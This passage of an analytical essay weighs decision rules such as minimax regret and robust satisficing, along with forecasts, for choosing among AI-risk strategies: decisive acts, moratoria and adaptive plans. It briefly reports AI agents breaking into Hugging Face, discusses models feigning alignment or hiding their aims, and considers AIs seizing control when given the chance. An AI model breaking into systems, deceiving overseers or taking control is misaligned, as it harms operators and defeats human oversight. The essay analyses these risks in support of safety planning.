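Suppose somebody now proposes building AI as fast as possible with no precautions. This plan scores 100 if alignment is easy and countries cooperate, and 0 in every other future. It raises the best score in the easy, cooperative future from 90 to 100, which raises the decisive act's regret there from 50 to 60, so the screen vetoes the act. The reckless plan also fails, with a worst regret of 80. The decisive act therefore fails because of a plan that nobody would carry out and that provides no new information about the act.

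Adding a plan can also help the decisive act. Suppose the new plan is a more ruthless version that scores 100 in the hard world where the original act works and 0 everywhere else. Staged defence's regret in that world rises from 45 to 65, while the original act's worst regret stays at 50, so the original act now beats staged defence under minimax regret. The ruthless version has a worst regret of 90, so it is not chosen.

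Decision theorists say that such a rule violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding or removing an option shouldn't change how people choose among the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats this as a well-known feature of rules based on minimax regret. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player called Ida thinks the chance that her opponent makes a certain move is between 25 and 100 per cent. She wants to minimise regret, and she rates three of her four actions equally good. When one of the three is removed, she prefers one of the remaining two to the other, although neither has changed. This can't happen if she ranks actions by their worst expected result.

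*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves the stronger result that if a plan has the lowest cost in at least one scenario, adding an option with suitably chosen costs can make that plan the minimax-regret choice. The added option may need very large costs, so a scale that stops at 100 limits what it can do. Here, for example, no added option could make the gradual plan win, because the gradual plan's worst regret is at least 80 and that of staged defence can't exceed 80. Outcomes measured in dollars or lives may have no such limit. The result doesn't hold for a variant that uses median regret, which extreme costs affect less.

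*Maximin Safety* (2015), which proposes a rival to minimax regret, notes that adding an option that is never strictly the best in any future doesn't change minimax-regret choices. An analyst can therefore ignore inferior versions of existing plans and concentrate on any plan that is strictly the best in some future. The analyst mainly needs to check whether anyone could carry out such a plan. If the reckless plan depends on a level of cooperation that no government would offer, it doesn't belong on the list, and the decisive act's regret goes back to 50.

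Mogensen and Thorstad think a screen should avoid the problem altogether. They explain why by comparing plans to candidates in an election. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. If each person votes for one policy, the combination wins. But if the combination comes in two versions, one with a larger subsidy than the other, and its supporters split evenly between them, each version gets 30 per cent and the tax alone wins with 40.

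Under *approval voting*, people vote for every option they find acceptable. Most supporters of one combination would presumably approve of the other too, so offering two versions would do no harm. Mogensen and Thorstad see satisficing as a kind of approval voting in which each committee member approves every plan that is good enough given that member's probabilities.

They consider vote-splitting even more troubling for plans than for politicians, because analysts can divide a plan into as many versions as they like. A programme to install monitoring devices could take three months or four, and cover 95 per cent of data centres or all of them. A sensible rule's verdict on other plans shouldn't depend on whether somebody lists these versions separately.

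Approval voting protects against this only if adding an option doesn't change which of the existing options voters find acceptable. This holds for a fixed threshold, since a plan that scores at least 50 in three futures still does after somebody adds ten other plans, but not for a threshold based on regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend fixed thresholds, although RDM's developers usually measure performance by regret.

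In 2003, Lempert and two colleagues defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives they had. Politicians do have to answer for what they could have done. But Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more that an irrelevant plan shouldn't decide the result. The example of the reckless plan supports their view. If alignment turned out to be easy, the reckless plan's supporters could say the decisive act had left the world 60 points worse off, but only by comparing the act with a plan that would have been fatal in every other future.

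They also argue that fixed thresholds suit catastrophes better. If runaway global warming made the earth uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that nobody could have prevented it. In the table, staged defence has no regret in the hard world where the act backfires, because no other plan does better there, but it still scores only 20. If a score of 20 means that most people die, a report that gives only regrets would leave out the most important fact about that future.

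Regret does have one advantage here, because adding a disaster that no plan can prevent doesn't change its results. Suppose the analyst adds a sixth future in which alignment is impossible and every plan scores 0. The choice of plan makes no difference in that future, so every plan has a regret of 0 there. But a floor now rejects all three plans, and the gradual plan and staged defence no longer score 50 in most futures, only in three out of six.

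The analyst could set the screen to ignore any future in which no plan reaches the threshold, but then the result would again depend on which plans are listed. If somebody invents a plan that scores 10 in the sixth future, that future counts again and the other plans fail because of it. A better remedy is to use the fixed threshold to show where each plan leads to catastrophe, and regret to show where a different plan would have prevented it.

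Mogensen and Thorstad don't claim to have proved that satisficing is the best rule. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite but worse than other methods that need no threshold, and they regard this as the strongest remaining obstacle to their case. People judge voting methods partly by whether they tend to elect an option that would beat each of the others in a two-way contest. If each future in the table has one vote, the gradual plan and staged defence both beat the decisive act by four votes to one. Against each other they draw, with two votes each and one future undecided. But these two-way contests ignore the size of a victory, so the decisive act's 80-point lead over the gradual plan in one hard world counts no more than its 10-point deficit in the other.

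### Whether counting futures brings probability back

The result of a rule that requires success in "most" futures depends on how the analyst divides them up. In the table, the decisive act works only in the hard world, which is one of five futures. The analyst could split that world in two, so that the dangerous AI comes from a company in one version and from an army in the other, with the same scores in both. The gradual plan and staged defence would then succeed in three of six futures, which isn't most, so no plan would pass. If the analyst splits the hard world into five versions instead, the decisive act succeeds in five of nine futures and becomes the only plan to pass.

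Anyone who thinks the first count was fair must explain why that hard world deserves one-fifth of the total weight, and such a weight looks very much like a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as a serious problem for robust satisficing, since its supporters adopted it because they thought nobody had good enough evidence to assign probabilities.

The method's predecessors had the same problem. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed choosing the plan that comes out best under the largest share of all possible sets of probabilities, with every set counting equally. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta measured the robustness of a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that it leaves open. They acknowledged that this amounts to treating all the outcomes as equally likely and valuing each acceptable one at 1 and the rest at 0. An analyst who counts futures without weighting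 them does much the same.

Weighting sets of probabilities instead of futures may not help. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that uncertainty about which probabilities are correct reduces to ordinary probability. Suppose an analyst can't decide whether the chance of a hard world is 20 per cent or 80 per cent, and gives each estimate equal weight. The analyst's own chance of a hard world is then 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 80, or 50 per cent, which is the kind of single figure the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

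Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. Savage's argument assumes that exactly one member of the committee has the correct probabilities. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, deny this. Joyce thinks that even a perfectly rational person should hold an imprecise opinion when the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous. On this view, the whole committee represents the right state of mind, and no single member could be the correct one. If 60 per cent of the committee approves a plan, that figure measures how widely the evidence supports the plan, not the chance that it is acceptable.

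"Robustness Screening and the Case for Decisive Action on AI Risk" leaves open how many people this reply will persuade. A large share of the committee may seem impressive only because people are implicitly treating it as a probability. RDM's developers also tend to describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that there are correct ones that nobody has found. If so, the committee's members are competing guesses at the correct probabilities, and the reply fails.

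The reply fails when the screen counts futures, as RDM normally does. Exactly one future will happen, so the futures are rival possibilities and weights on them behave like probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad find this version of the objection "harder to evade" and don't answer it.

Floors and minimax regret don't have this problem. Splitting a future into five identical versions changes neither a plan's worst score nor its worst regret. But those rules avoid the problem by judging each plan on a single future, however far-fetched that future may be.

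The objection does less damage to RDM as its developers describe it. The southern Californian water plan failed in about 120 of 200 simulated futures, but this didn't mean it had a 60 per cent chance of failing. The agency learned more from the conditions that caused the failures, and it would have found the same conditions in a differently balanced set of futures. A veto based on the count alone is more vulnerable, because the count depends on that balance. Anyone who uses a screen to reject a decisive act because it fails in most futures has to defend the weight that the count gives to the hard worlds.

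## Which futures are counted, and how likely the hard ones are

An analyst can largely determine a screen's result by choosing which futures to include. In the invented table of five futures and three plans, the decisive act scores at least 50 in only one future, so it fails a screen that requires success in most of them. An analyst who is sure that alignment is hard might drop the three milder futures. The decisive act is then the only plan that reaches 50 in either of the two hard futures that remain. Its worst regret falls from 50 to 20, while the worst regret is 45 for staged defence and 80 for the gradual plan.

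Another analyst might exclude the hard worlds as too far-fetched. In the three remaining futures, no plan beats the gradual one, and the decisive act always scores below 50. Both analysts use the same scores, and both can truthfully say they tested the plans against a range of futures.

### What happened when water planners changed the futures

In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) measured how much the choice of futures matters in water planning. They used a standard imaginary problem in which a town earns money by polluting a lake but may push the lake past a tipping point. They scored 4,611 pollution plans against hundreds of sets of futures. The futures differed in five unknowns, such as how fast the lake cleans itself. Some sets covered the possibilities evenly, some clustered around four contrasting futures, and others ran in a line from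 the worst conditions to the best.

The plans' robustness scores often changed by more than 10 per cent from one kind of set to another, but their ranking usually changed very little, so the town would have chosen much the same plan whichever set it used. The choice of set matters more when a screen is used to veto plans than when it is used to rank them, because a plan near the threshold can pass with one set and fail with another even if its rank stays the same.

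All the sets in the lake study also drew on the same ranges for the five unknowns. McPhail and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on airport planning that changed the range. A fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of demand, but worse when they covered a wide range. Leaving the hard worlds out of an AI ensemble also changes the range, which is more serious than changing the set of futures within the same range.

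The Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of rights-holders compete for limited water, gave a less reassuring result than the lake. In *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, Quinn and colleagues built one ensemble of futures from recent history, one from climate projections, one from reconstructions of the distant past, and a fourth wide enough to span the other three. Both the ranking of water users by robustness and the conditions that seemed to cause the most trouble differed between ensembles. Many planners call an analysis "scenario-neutral" if it doesn't judge how likely the futures are. Quinn and colleagues point out that such an analysis still makes assumptions about how far each unknown can vary and whether the unknowns vary independently.

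It is doubtful that the difficulty of alignment and the strength of defences against AI attacks are independent. Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, expect that if alignment is hard, attackers will tend to have the advantage, because reliable defensive AI will be hard to build and unreliable defensive AI will be more dangerous. An analyst who varies the two separately will include many futures in which alignment is hard but defences still hold, and these will make staged defence look better than it should.

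*Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020), the DMDU Society's commentary on the river study, explains that analysts usually treat futures as equally likely at first and later ask the people affected to judge how likely they are. In *Different models, different answers in water resource planning*, Cook (2020) reports that the researchers advise planners to work with many competing hypotheses. For AI, people who expect a hard world and people who don't could each build an ensemble, and an analyst could run the same screen on both. If a plan passed both times, neither group could blame the result on the other's choice of futures. In the invented table, minimax regret would give the two groups opposite answers, the decisive act for the hard worlds and the gradual plan for the milder ones.

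### How likely the hard world has to be

The alternative to leaving futures out is to give them weights. Let p be the probability of the hard world in which the decisive act works, and let the other four futures share the rest equally. The expected scores are then

gradual plan: 57.5 × (1 − p)

staged defence: 55 − 20p

decisive act: 32.5 + 47.5p

| p | Gradual plan | Staged defence | Decisive act |
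|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54.6 | 54.0 | 34.9 |
| 20% | 46.0 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| 50% | 28.8 | 45.0 | 56.3 |

The gradual plan has the highest expected score if p is below about 7 per cent. Staged defence scores highest from there up to one third, and the decisive act scores highest above one third. If staged defence isn't available, the decisive act scores higher than the gradual plan once p is above about 24 per cent.

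Much of the disagreement over decisive action is therefore about p. People who put p at 3 per cent and people who put it at 60 per cent will recommend different plans, even if they agree on every score and all use expected value.

These break-even points hold only for the invented scores. If staged defence scored 50 instead of 35 in the hard world where the act works, the decisive act would come out ahead only if p were above about 43 per cent.

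p is the chance that alignment is hard *and* the act succeeds, not just the chance that alignment is hard. At the break-even point of one third, the two hard worlds have a combined probability of 50 per cent, and the act has a two-thirds chance of working in a hard world. If that chance were only half, with the three milder futures still equally likely, the probability of a hard world would have to exceed 65 per cent for the act to be the better choice. If the act's chance of working in a hard world were below about 31 per cent, staged defence would be the better choice even for someone certain that the world was hard.

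Pessimism about alignment can therefore count against a decisive act. Yudkowsky is almost certain that the world is hard, and by 2022 he thought nobody was on course to build an AI that could safely perform a pivotal act. If he is right, p is small for an act that depends on such an AI. A worldwide halt doesn't depend on one, but its supporters must still estimate the chance that governments would agree to it and enforce it.

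### Planning as if the world is hard

A common argument for concentrating on worlds where alignment is hard is that the choice of plan matters more there. If alignment is easy, most plans will work, but if it is hard, the choice may decide whether anyone survives. This argument doesn't require hard worlds to be the most likely.

The forum post *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* applies this kind of reasoning to research. It multiplies the probability of a hard world by what people could achieve there, and compares the result with the same product for an easy world. Suppose the hard world has a probability of 30 per cent and the easy world 70 per cent. A research programme that raises the chance of survival in the hard world from 10 to 20 per cent adds 3 percentage points to the overall chance. One that raises the chance of survival in the easy world from 95 to 97 per cent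 adds only 1.4 points. The post argues that the hard world is likely enough, and a plan for it workable enough, to justify carrying on.

This argument works better for research than for drastic acts. If alignment turns out to be easy, designing a method for the hard case will have wasted some money and time, whereas a decisive act does damage whether or not it was needed. Most plans do well in an easy world, but in the invented table the decisive act does not.

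The post was a reply to people who acted as if alignment were easy, on the grounds that everyone was doomed if it wasn't. They called this "playing their outs", after the cards that could still win a losing hand. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* had recommended the phrase as a less depressing attitude for people who accept Yudkowsky's view that humanity is very likely doomed. But the same reasoning can be used to support almost any plan. For example, a supporter of a decisive act could say that humanity is lost unless the act works, so people should assume it will.

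Yudkowsky has warned against this. In an essay that treats human survival as very unlikely, he considers someone who argues that all the value lies in the futures where their clever scheme succeeds. He answers that people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They assume away each unpleasant fact because they would be doomed if it were true, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real. If this kind of argument ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, he says, a person could use it only once.

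Suppose a decisive act is worthwhile only if alignment is hard, a group is ready in time, the technology works and other countries don't undo the result. If each condition has a 70 per cent chance given that the earlier ones hold, p is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, which is below the one-third break-even point.

Yudkowsky would cut the estimate further. He suggests that in an unfamiliar field, a scheme that seems certain to work may really have a 50 per cent chance, and one that seems to have a 40 per cent chance has none. He adds that desperate schemes are usually harmful, partly because they take resources from people working on the problem as it is. He wants people to prepare for the world they expect, so that they can take advantage if something turns out to be easier than they thought. Strategists who favour decisive action can accept all this, but they then have to defend their plan on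 its real chance of working.

His way of measuring progress is also meant to discourage wishful thinking. He counts changes in the *log odds* of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Doubling the odds always counts as the same amount of progress, though it raises a 50 per cent chance of survival to 67 per cent and a 0.1 per cent chance only to 0.2 per cent. A planner who counts percentage points and isn't sure which chance we start with will therefore put much of the effort into what would help if the chance is 50 per cent, because it achieves more there. One reader pointed out that counting log odds removes this reason to favour the 50 per cent case.

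Percentage points are better than log odds for choosing between plans because they show how much each plan changes the chance that people live. Log odds may help researchers who would otherwise give up or talk themselves into false hope. Both measures still require an honest estimate of p.

*Saturating the Difficulty Levels of Alignment* proposes dividing research across the possible levels of difficulty, roughly in proportion to how likely each one is. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, some people should work on solutions that would be enough if it is easy, and others on solutions for harder cases. This is sensible for research and funding. A decisive act is harder to divide, because stopping a third of the dangerous AI projects would not give the world a third of the protection. But the preparations can be divided. For example, a government could fund work on verifying a halt without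 having decided to impose one.

### The evidence on how hard alignment is

The basic argument for a hard world is that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations more readily than its good behaviour. *A central AI alignment problem* predicts that some team will eventually build an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most impressive feats. Humans can build rockets because their general abilities turned out to work for rockets, even though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. If an AI's abilities carry over in this way but its alignment doesn't, training that worked well on a weaker system may fail just when the system becomes dangerous.

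*Giving AIs safe motivations* adds a difficulty with testing. People who rely on an AI's motives for their safety need it to turn down real opportunities to take control. They can't find out directly whether it will without giving it such an opportunity, and if it takes control, they can't start again. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, which makes it hard to show that the world is easy.

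Several readers of the post on hard alignment thought the evidence increasingly suggested that alignment would be easier. Language models seem to pick up a good understanding of human values by learning to predict text. If so, training may only need to connect that understanding to the model's behavior. One reader argued that training would tend to find this simple solution, because a model that pretended to be aligned would need long-term goals of its own, a good grasp of its situation and considerable skill at deception.

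Another reader had high hopes for a technique that builds human preferences into the first stage of training. In early tests, it made a model better at writing correctly formatted code and less likely to reveal personal information. Others replied that the tested models predicted text, and that nobody knew what would happen when developers trained them further to pursue goals. A model can also understand what people want without having that as its goal.

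Developers have since built such agents, and some have behaved badly. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which is evidence against the view that AI systems will be aligned without deliberate effort.

The break-in is weaker evidence for a hard world as defined here, one in which gradual measures fail. If developers can keep finding and correcting faults, alignment may be difficult but manageable. But they may be correcting only the faults they can see. Yudkowsky expects the worst faults to appear only in more capable systems, so he can accept every success so far without changing his forecast. His view could be right, but this makes it hard to test.

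*Understanding how hard alignment is* argues that even if alignment is hard, learning how hard it is may be much easier than solving it. If so, research into its difficulty would be unusually valuable, because it could move p across a break-even point and change which plan is best. But the post concedes that earlier attempts to find predictions on which optimists and pessimists disagree have not been very successful.

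Without such a test, many people borrow their estimate of p from someone they trust. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* advises against borrowing Yudkowsky's. Its author went through Yudkowsky's older writing and got the impression that dramatic, confident beliefs about technology had guided each stage of his career, and that the older beliefs had turned out to be wrong. This is a good reason not to take his estimate on trust, but his arguments have to be judged separately. The same caution applies to the estimates of company leaders, who have money at stake.

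### Which strategy suits which world

Martin and colleagues have made the most direct comparison of strategies at different levels of difficulty. They consider three:

- **Cooperative development.** Governments regulate AI, nationally and through international agreements, so that trustworthy developers stay ahead and use their lead to spread defences widely. Buterin's defensive approach belongs here.
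- **Strategic advantage.** The United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first, so that it can protect the world from a dominant position.
- **Global moratorium.** Countries jointly slow or stop the development of AI above a certain level of ability, to gain time for work on alignment and defence. MIRI favours this strategy.

The table below simplifies their conclusions. Its columns show the time until AI can do any economically or scientifically relevant job that a person could do remotely.

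| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderately hard | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with much stronger oversight, or in some cases strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

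Bold action does better when time is short, but which bold action makes sense depends on how hard alignment is. Strategic advantage depends on somebody building powerful AI that does what it is told. If alignment is very hard, nobody can do that, and it no longer matters who wins the race. A forcible act that relies on a superintelligent AI has the same weakness. In the hardest worlds, the case for stopping AI is therefore stronger than the case for using it, and Yudkowsky's proposals moved in that direction too.

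Martin and colleagues base the comparison on their own judgement, not on simulations, and they make two large assumptions. They treat all three strategies as possible, although they think cooperative development would be the easiest to get adopted and a moratorium the hardest. They also assume that the reader has no preference between the strategies before considering difficulty and time. A reader who expects a national race to cause a war should therefore rate strategic advantage lower in every cell.

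Each cell also describes the best strategy for someone who already knows how hard alignment is. One reader objected that nobody knows this, and that even a modest chance that alignment is hard favours a moratorium, since a misaligned AI would do far more harm than a delay. One author, replying for the team, agreed that a moratorium would probably do better if they allowed for this uncertainty. But the author also warned that if alignment is feasible, a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome of all, because careful developers would lose their lead and the chance to build defences before somebody else built a dangerous AI. The reader was right that the uncertainty matters, but for the reason the author gave, the chance that a halt will hold matters as much as the chance that alignment is hard.

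Martin and colleagues treat cooperative development as the default, partly because governments could later tighten it into a moratorium or switch to a race. Moving away from a race would be much harder, since rivals would by then distrust each other and be racing too. Governments could move from a moratorium to cooperative development, but if chips had kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance very suddenly when the moratorium ended.

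Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) reach a similar view from international relations. They compare stopping the spread of dangerous AI, letting countries verify one another's compliance with agreed rules, and giving an international body a monopoly. They conclude that it is too early to tell which is most feasible, but that several policies would bring a high return under all three. Governments could adopt those policies without agreeing on p, provided doing so doesn't use up the time needed for a stronger measure.

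## Whether it is safer to wait or to act early

People who disagree about how likely the hard world is may still agree to start modestly and do something drastic only if the evidence justifies it. If this plan works, vetoing a decisive act today does little harm, because governments can carry it out later. The plan fails if the evidence comes too late, or if the act has become impossible by then.

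### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a standard argument for waiting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a wilderness that someone wants to develop. Nobody knows yet how much people will value it in future, and development can't be undone.

Suppose a dam would be worth 60, and the untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. The valley is worth 50 on average, so a government that must make a final choice now should build the dam. But if the government will learn the valley's true value next year, it should wait. Half the time it will keep a valley worth 100, and the other half it will build the dam and get 60, for an average of 80. That is 20 more than building now, before subtracting the cost of a year's delay.

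Economists call this extra 20 the *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It doesn't depend on the government in the example disliking risk, since the government compares only averages.

The same reasoning applies to the plan to put a monitoring device in every large data centre. A flaw in the devices might give somebody permanent control of the world's computing, whereas a government that has only written standards so far can still install the devices next year. So even someone who thinks the plan is good on average has a reason to wait.

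But missing the chance to act can be just as permanent. If somebody builds an AI that nobody can control while governments are still gathering evidence, the governments can't go back and stop it. The OECD points out that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. Under the 1992 climate convention, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. The IPCC (2007), the UN's climate science panel, cites the convention on this point.

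Option value therefore favours whichever course is easier to reverse, which may not be the milder one. A forcible act is hard to reverse, but so is the gradual plan if it ends with an uncontrollable AI. A negotiated halt is easier to reverse, since MIRI's proposed treaty lets countries leave. Both supporters and opponents of a halt can therefore use Arrow and Fisher's argument.

The argument also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whatever the government decided about development. AI is different because much of the best evidence on how hard alignment is comes from building more capable systems. People who let development continue while they wait for that evidence are relying on developers to move closer to the danger. A halt would reduce the danger but also slow learning, since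 there would be no new models to study.

### Adaptive plans

An *adaptive plan* starts with modest measures and specifies in advance which signs, called *signposts*, will trigger stronger ones. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who work on water management in the Netherlands, developed a well-known version called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners draw a chart that looks like a metro map. Each line is a measure, such as raising a dyke, and it ends at the conditions in which the measure stops working. Planners have to change lines before that point, and the map shows which other lines they can still reach. A new measure takes time to build, so the trigger has to come well before the old measure fails.

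Robustness screening helps planners choose the signposts, because the conditions in which a plan fails are the ones to watch for. Lempert (2016) describes a RAND water study that looked for such conditions across 24,000 futures, using 26 performance measures that ranged from water supply to recreation.

A decisive act against AI could be the last line on such a map. In the invented table of five futures and three plans, suppose governments begin with the gradual plan and switch to the decisive act if they see signs of the hard world in which the act would work. Let p be the probability of that world, and let the other four futures be equally likely. Let s be the chance that the signs come in time, with no false alarms. The expected scores are

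act now: 32.5 × (1 − p) + 80p

wait for signs: 57.5 × (1 − p) + 80sp

Waiting gains an average of 25 points in the other four futures, because it avoids an unnecessary or failed act. It loses 80 points if the signs don't come in time. Waiting is therefore better when

s > 1 − 0.3125 × (1 − p) / p

The table below gives the minimum value of s. The last column is for governments that begin with staged defence instead. Staged defence scores 35 in that hard world even if the signs never appear.

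| Probability of the hard world where the act works | Starting with the gradual plan | Starting with staged defence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 42% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 50% |
| 80% | 92% | 88% |

Someone who puts p at 20 per cent should wait even if no warning will come, because acting now has a lower expected score than waiting. Someone who puts p at 80 per cent should wait only if the warning is nearly certain to come in time. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree about how reliable the warning signs are and still disagree about waiting.

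Delay does more harm if the act works less well when it comes late, perhaps because the dangerous AI has already spread. Suppose a late act scores 60 instead of 80. If p is 50 per cent, the signs must then appear early enough 92 per cent of the time for the gradual start to be worthwhile. If p is 80 per cent, it isn't worthwhile even if the signs always appear early enough. False alarms matter less. If they set off the act in one-fifth of the cases where it isn't needed, the share of the time that the signs must appear early enough rises from 69 to 75 per cent when p is 50 per cent.

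The signs might also fail to distinguish the hard world where the act works from the one where it backfires. That raises the requirement only to about 71 per cent, because the gradual plan scores 10 in the world where the act backfires, so little is lost by acting there. These figures all assume the act is available today. If it requires an AI that nobody has built, people can only decide now whether to commit to it.

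An analyst screening an adaptive plan must treat a late warning as a separate future. If the warning comes late in the hard world where the act would have worked, the plan that began with gradual measures scores 0, a regret of 80. It fails a floor of 10, just as the gradual plan did. The version that begins with staged defence scores 35 there, so its worst regret is 45 and it passes the floor. It also does at least as well as ordinary staged defence in every future, and better if the signs come in time. What people do while they wait therefore matters a lot in a cautious screen, because the screen includes the case where the signs fail, however reliable they are.

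### What lake, climate and flood planners have done

In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared maximising the expected result, following the precautionary principle, and three kinds of robustness. They used an earlier version of the lake problem that McPhail and colleagues used, in which pollution above an unknown threshold may turn the lake cloudy permanently. A robust plan could give up some of its best performance to depend less on assumptions, do well enough over a wide range of futures, or keep options open.

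The town's plan is adaptive. It has a starting level of pollution, a limit on how fast pollution may rise and a safety margin, and the town revises its estimate of the threshold every year. ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise for a university course, sets out the model:

next year's phosphorus = 0.2 × this year's phosphorus + natural inflow + the town's pollution

Once pollution in the lake passes the threshold, the lake recycles another 0.25 a year from within. The natural inflow averages 0.1, and the lake starts at 0.125. In the course's version, evidence from nearby lakes suggests a threshold of about 0.8, though it could be from 0.3 to 0.9. A town that fully trusts this evidence does best by starting with pollution of 0.31.

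If the threshold is 0.9, the plan works well, but if it is 0.3, an average year's inflow takes the lake to 0.025 + 0.1 + 0.31, or 0.435, after a single year. This ruins the lake before the town has had time to learn much. Even if the town then stops polluting altogether, the recycled phosphorus keeps the lake at about 0.44, so the water never clears. In the model, the town's measurements also become more accurate as the lake gets closer to the threshold, so the town gets its best warnings when it has the least room for error.

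The course instructor compared this plan with a very cautious one that starts at 0.01 and raises pollution by at most 0.01 a year. The bold plan had a regret of about 293 if the threshold was 0.3, while the cautious plan had a regret of about 8 if it was 0.9. If those are the only two possible thresholds, the town should choose the cautious plan once the chance of the lower one exceeds about 3 per cent. The figures are rough because the instructor couldn't fully reproduce the original model and estimated the cautious plan from a chart. But only a very large error would reverse the conclusion.

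Lempert and Collins found that all three kinds of robustness led to similar strategies. They concluded that robust strategies may be better than optimal ones if the uncertainty is deep enough and people have enough alternatives. The second condition is a problem for anyone whose only choices are a forcible act and business as usual.

More uncertainty doesn't always make people more careful. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* reviews lake studies in which a rational planner at first pollutes less as the threshold becomes harder to locate. If the uncertainty grows enough, the planner may go back to heavy pollution, because nobody can tell whether cutting it would make much difference. People who can't tell whether restraint would prevent an AI catastrophe may lose interest in it for the same reason.

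Climate researchers have found that robustness can favour spending more at the start. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, used a standard model of the climate and the economy. They added an irreversible shutdown of the ocean circulation that carries heat through the North Atlantic. One of their rules maximises

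β × expected result + (1 − β) × average of the worst cases

where β, between 0 and 1, is how far people trust their probabilities. Another maximises the expected result on condition that the worst cases stay above a floor. As McInerney and colleagues report, the more robust strategies cut emissions more in the near term than the strategy that simply maximised the expected result. Better information was also worth more under both of these rules. A government that uses a cautious screen for AI therefore has a stronger reason than others to pay for early warning.

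Lamontagne, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Robust abatement pathways to tolerable climate futures require immediate global action*, used an improved version of the same kind of model to separate the effects of policy from those of luck. They simulated more than five million futures, according to Tufts Now's *Few pathways to an acceptable climate future without immediate action* (2019), an account from the lead author's university. The futures differed in population, economic growth, technology and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, and the goal was to keep warming to 2°C by 2100.

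Few of the futures met the target. One way to meet it was to make energy production carbon-neutral by 2030, provided the climate's sensitivity was fairly low. If sensitivity was higher, it might already be too late in some scenarios. Despite the uncertainty, Lamontagne and colleagues found that how fast the world increased its emission cuts had more influence on long-term warming than anything else. They also found that early cuts would be very expensive and do little to reduce near-term warming, so the people who paid for them would see few of the benefits.

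London's flood planners could put off their largest decision. The Thames Barrier has protected the city from storm surges since the early 1980s, but rising seas will eventually make it inadequate. Under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, adopted in 2012, the authorities maintain and improve the existing defences and watch the sea level. The plan left the choice of a long-term replacement until about 2050, with the new defences due to be working by about 2070. If the water rises faster than expected, they can decide sooner.

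Waiting makes sense there because the sea rises slowly, people can measure it, and the old barrier still works in the meantime. Twenty years is long enough to build a replacement. The lake with the low threshold has none of these advantages, so its town needs to limit its pollution from the start.

The lake and climate studies offer some support for early restraint on AI, but very little for a forcible act that uses superintelligent AI. AI resembles the lake in some ways, since nobody knows where the danger begins and crossing that point might be irreversible. Polluting less costs the town income but can't turn the lake cloudy, and cutting carbon emissions can't trigger the climate disaster it is meant to prevent. A halt to AI development is similar, although enforcing it brings its own risk of war. Using superintelligent AI in a forcible act is more like treating the lake with an untested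 chemical, which might itself do the damage.

Those studies also drew on measurements and long records, which an analyst of AI lacks. An AI company might also conceal its progress, and a misaligned AI might conceal its aims. Someone judging how close a lake is to its threshold doesn't face that kind of deception from the lake.

### How much time forecasters expect

If very capable AI is decades away, governments can plan much as London does. Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all point to earlier dates than before, with many forecasts now clustering in the 2030s. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists reported on a discussion in which estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely. Several participants thought the shortening forecasts strengthened the case for early, precautionary planning.

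A date in the 2030s would leave between about three and thirteen years from the end of 2026. That may be long enough to negotiate a treaty and build the means to verify it if governments begin now, but it may not be if they wait for a decisive sign. Yudkowsky expected a period of three months to two years in which only a few developers would have AGI. If the sign came at the start of that period, there might be just enough time for a three-month programme to install monitoring devices, but not for a treaty that takes three years to negotiate.

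These forecasts also concern only when AI will match people at most kinds of work, so even an exact date for AGI would not settle when people will learn how hard AI is to align. They could learn this years before AGI, which would make waiting fairly safe, or only when the dangerous systems arrive, as Yudkowsky expects for the worst faults.

Participants in the January discussion thought that ordinary benchmarks are poor guides to strategic risk. They suggested watching for systems that automate much of research and development, work on their own for long periods, or affect military outcomes. But these are signs of ability, and they would appear in easy worlds too. A trigger for the decisive act in the invented example also needs evidence that alignment is failing in ways developers can't correct, which the break-in at Hugging Face didn't provide.

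### What players did in RAND's crisis exercises

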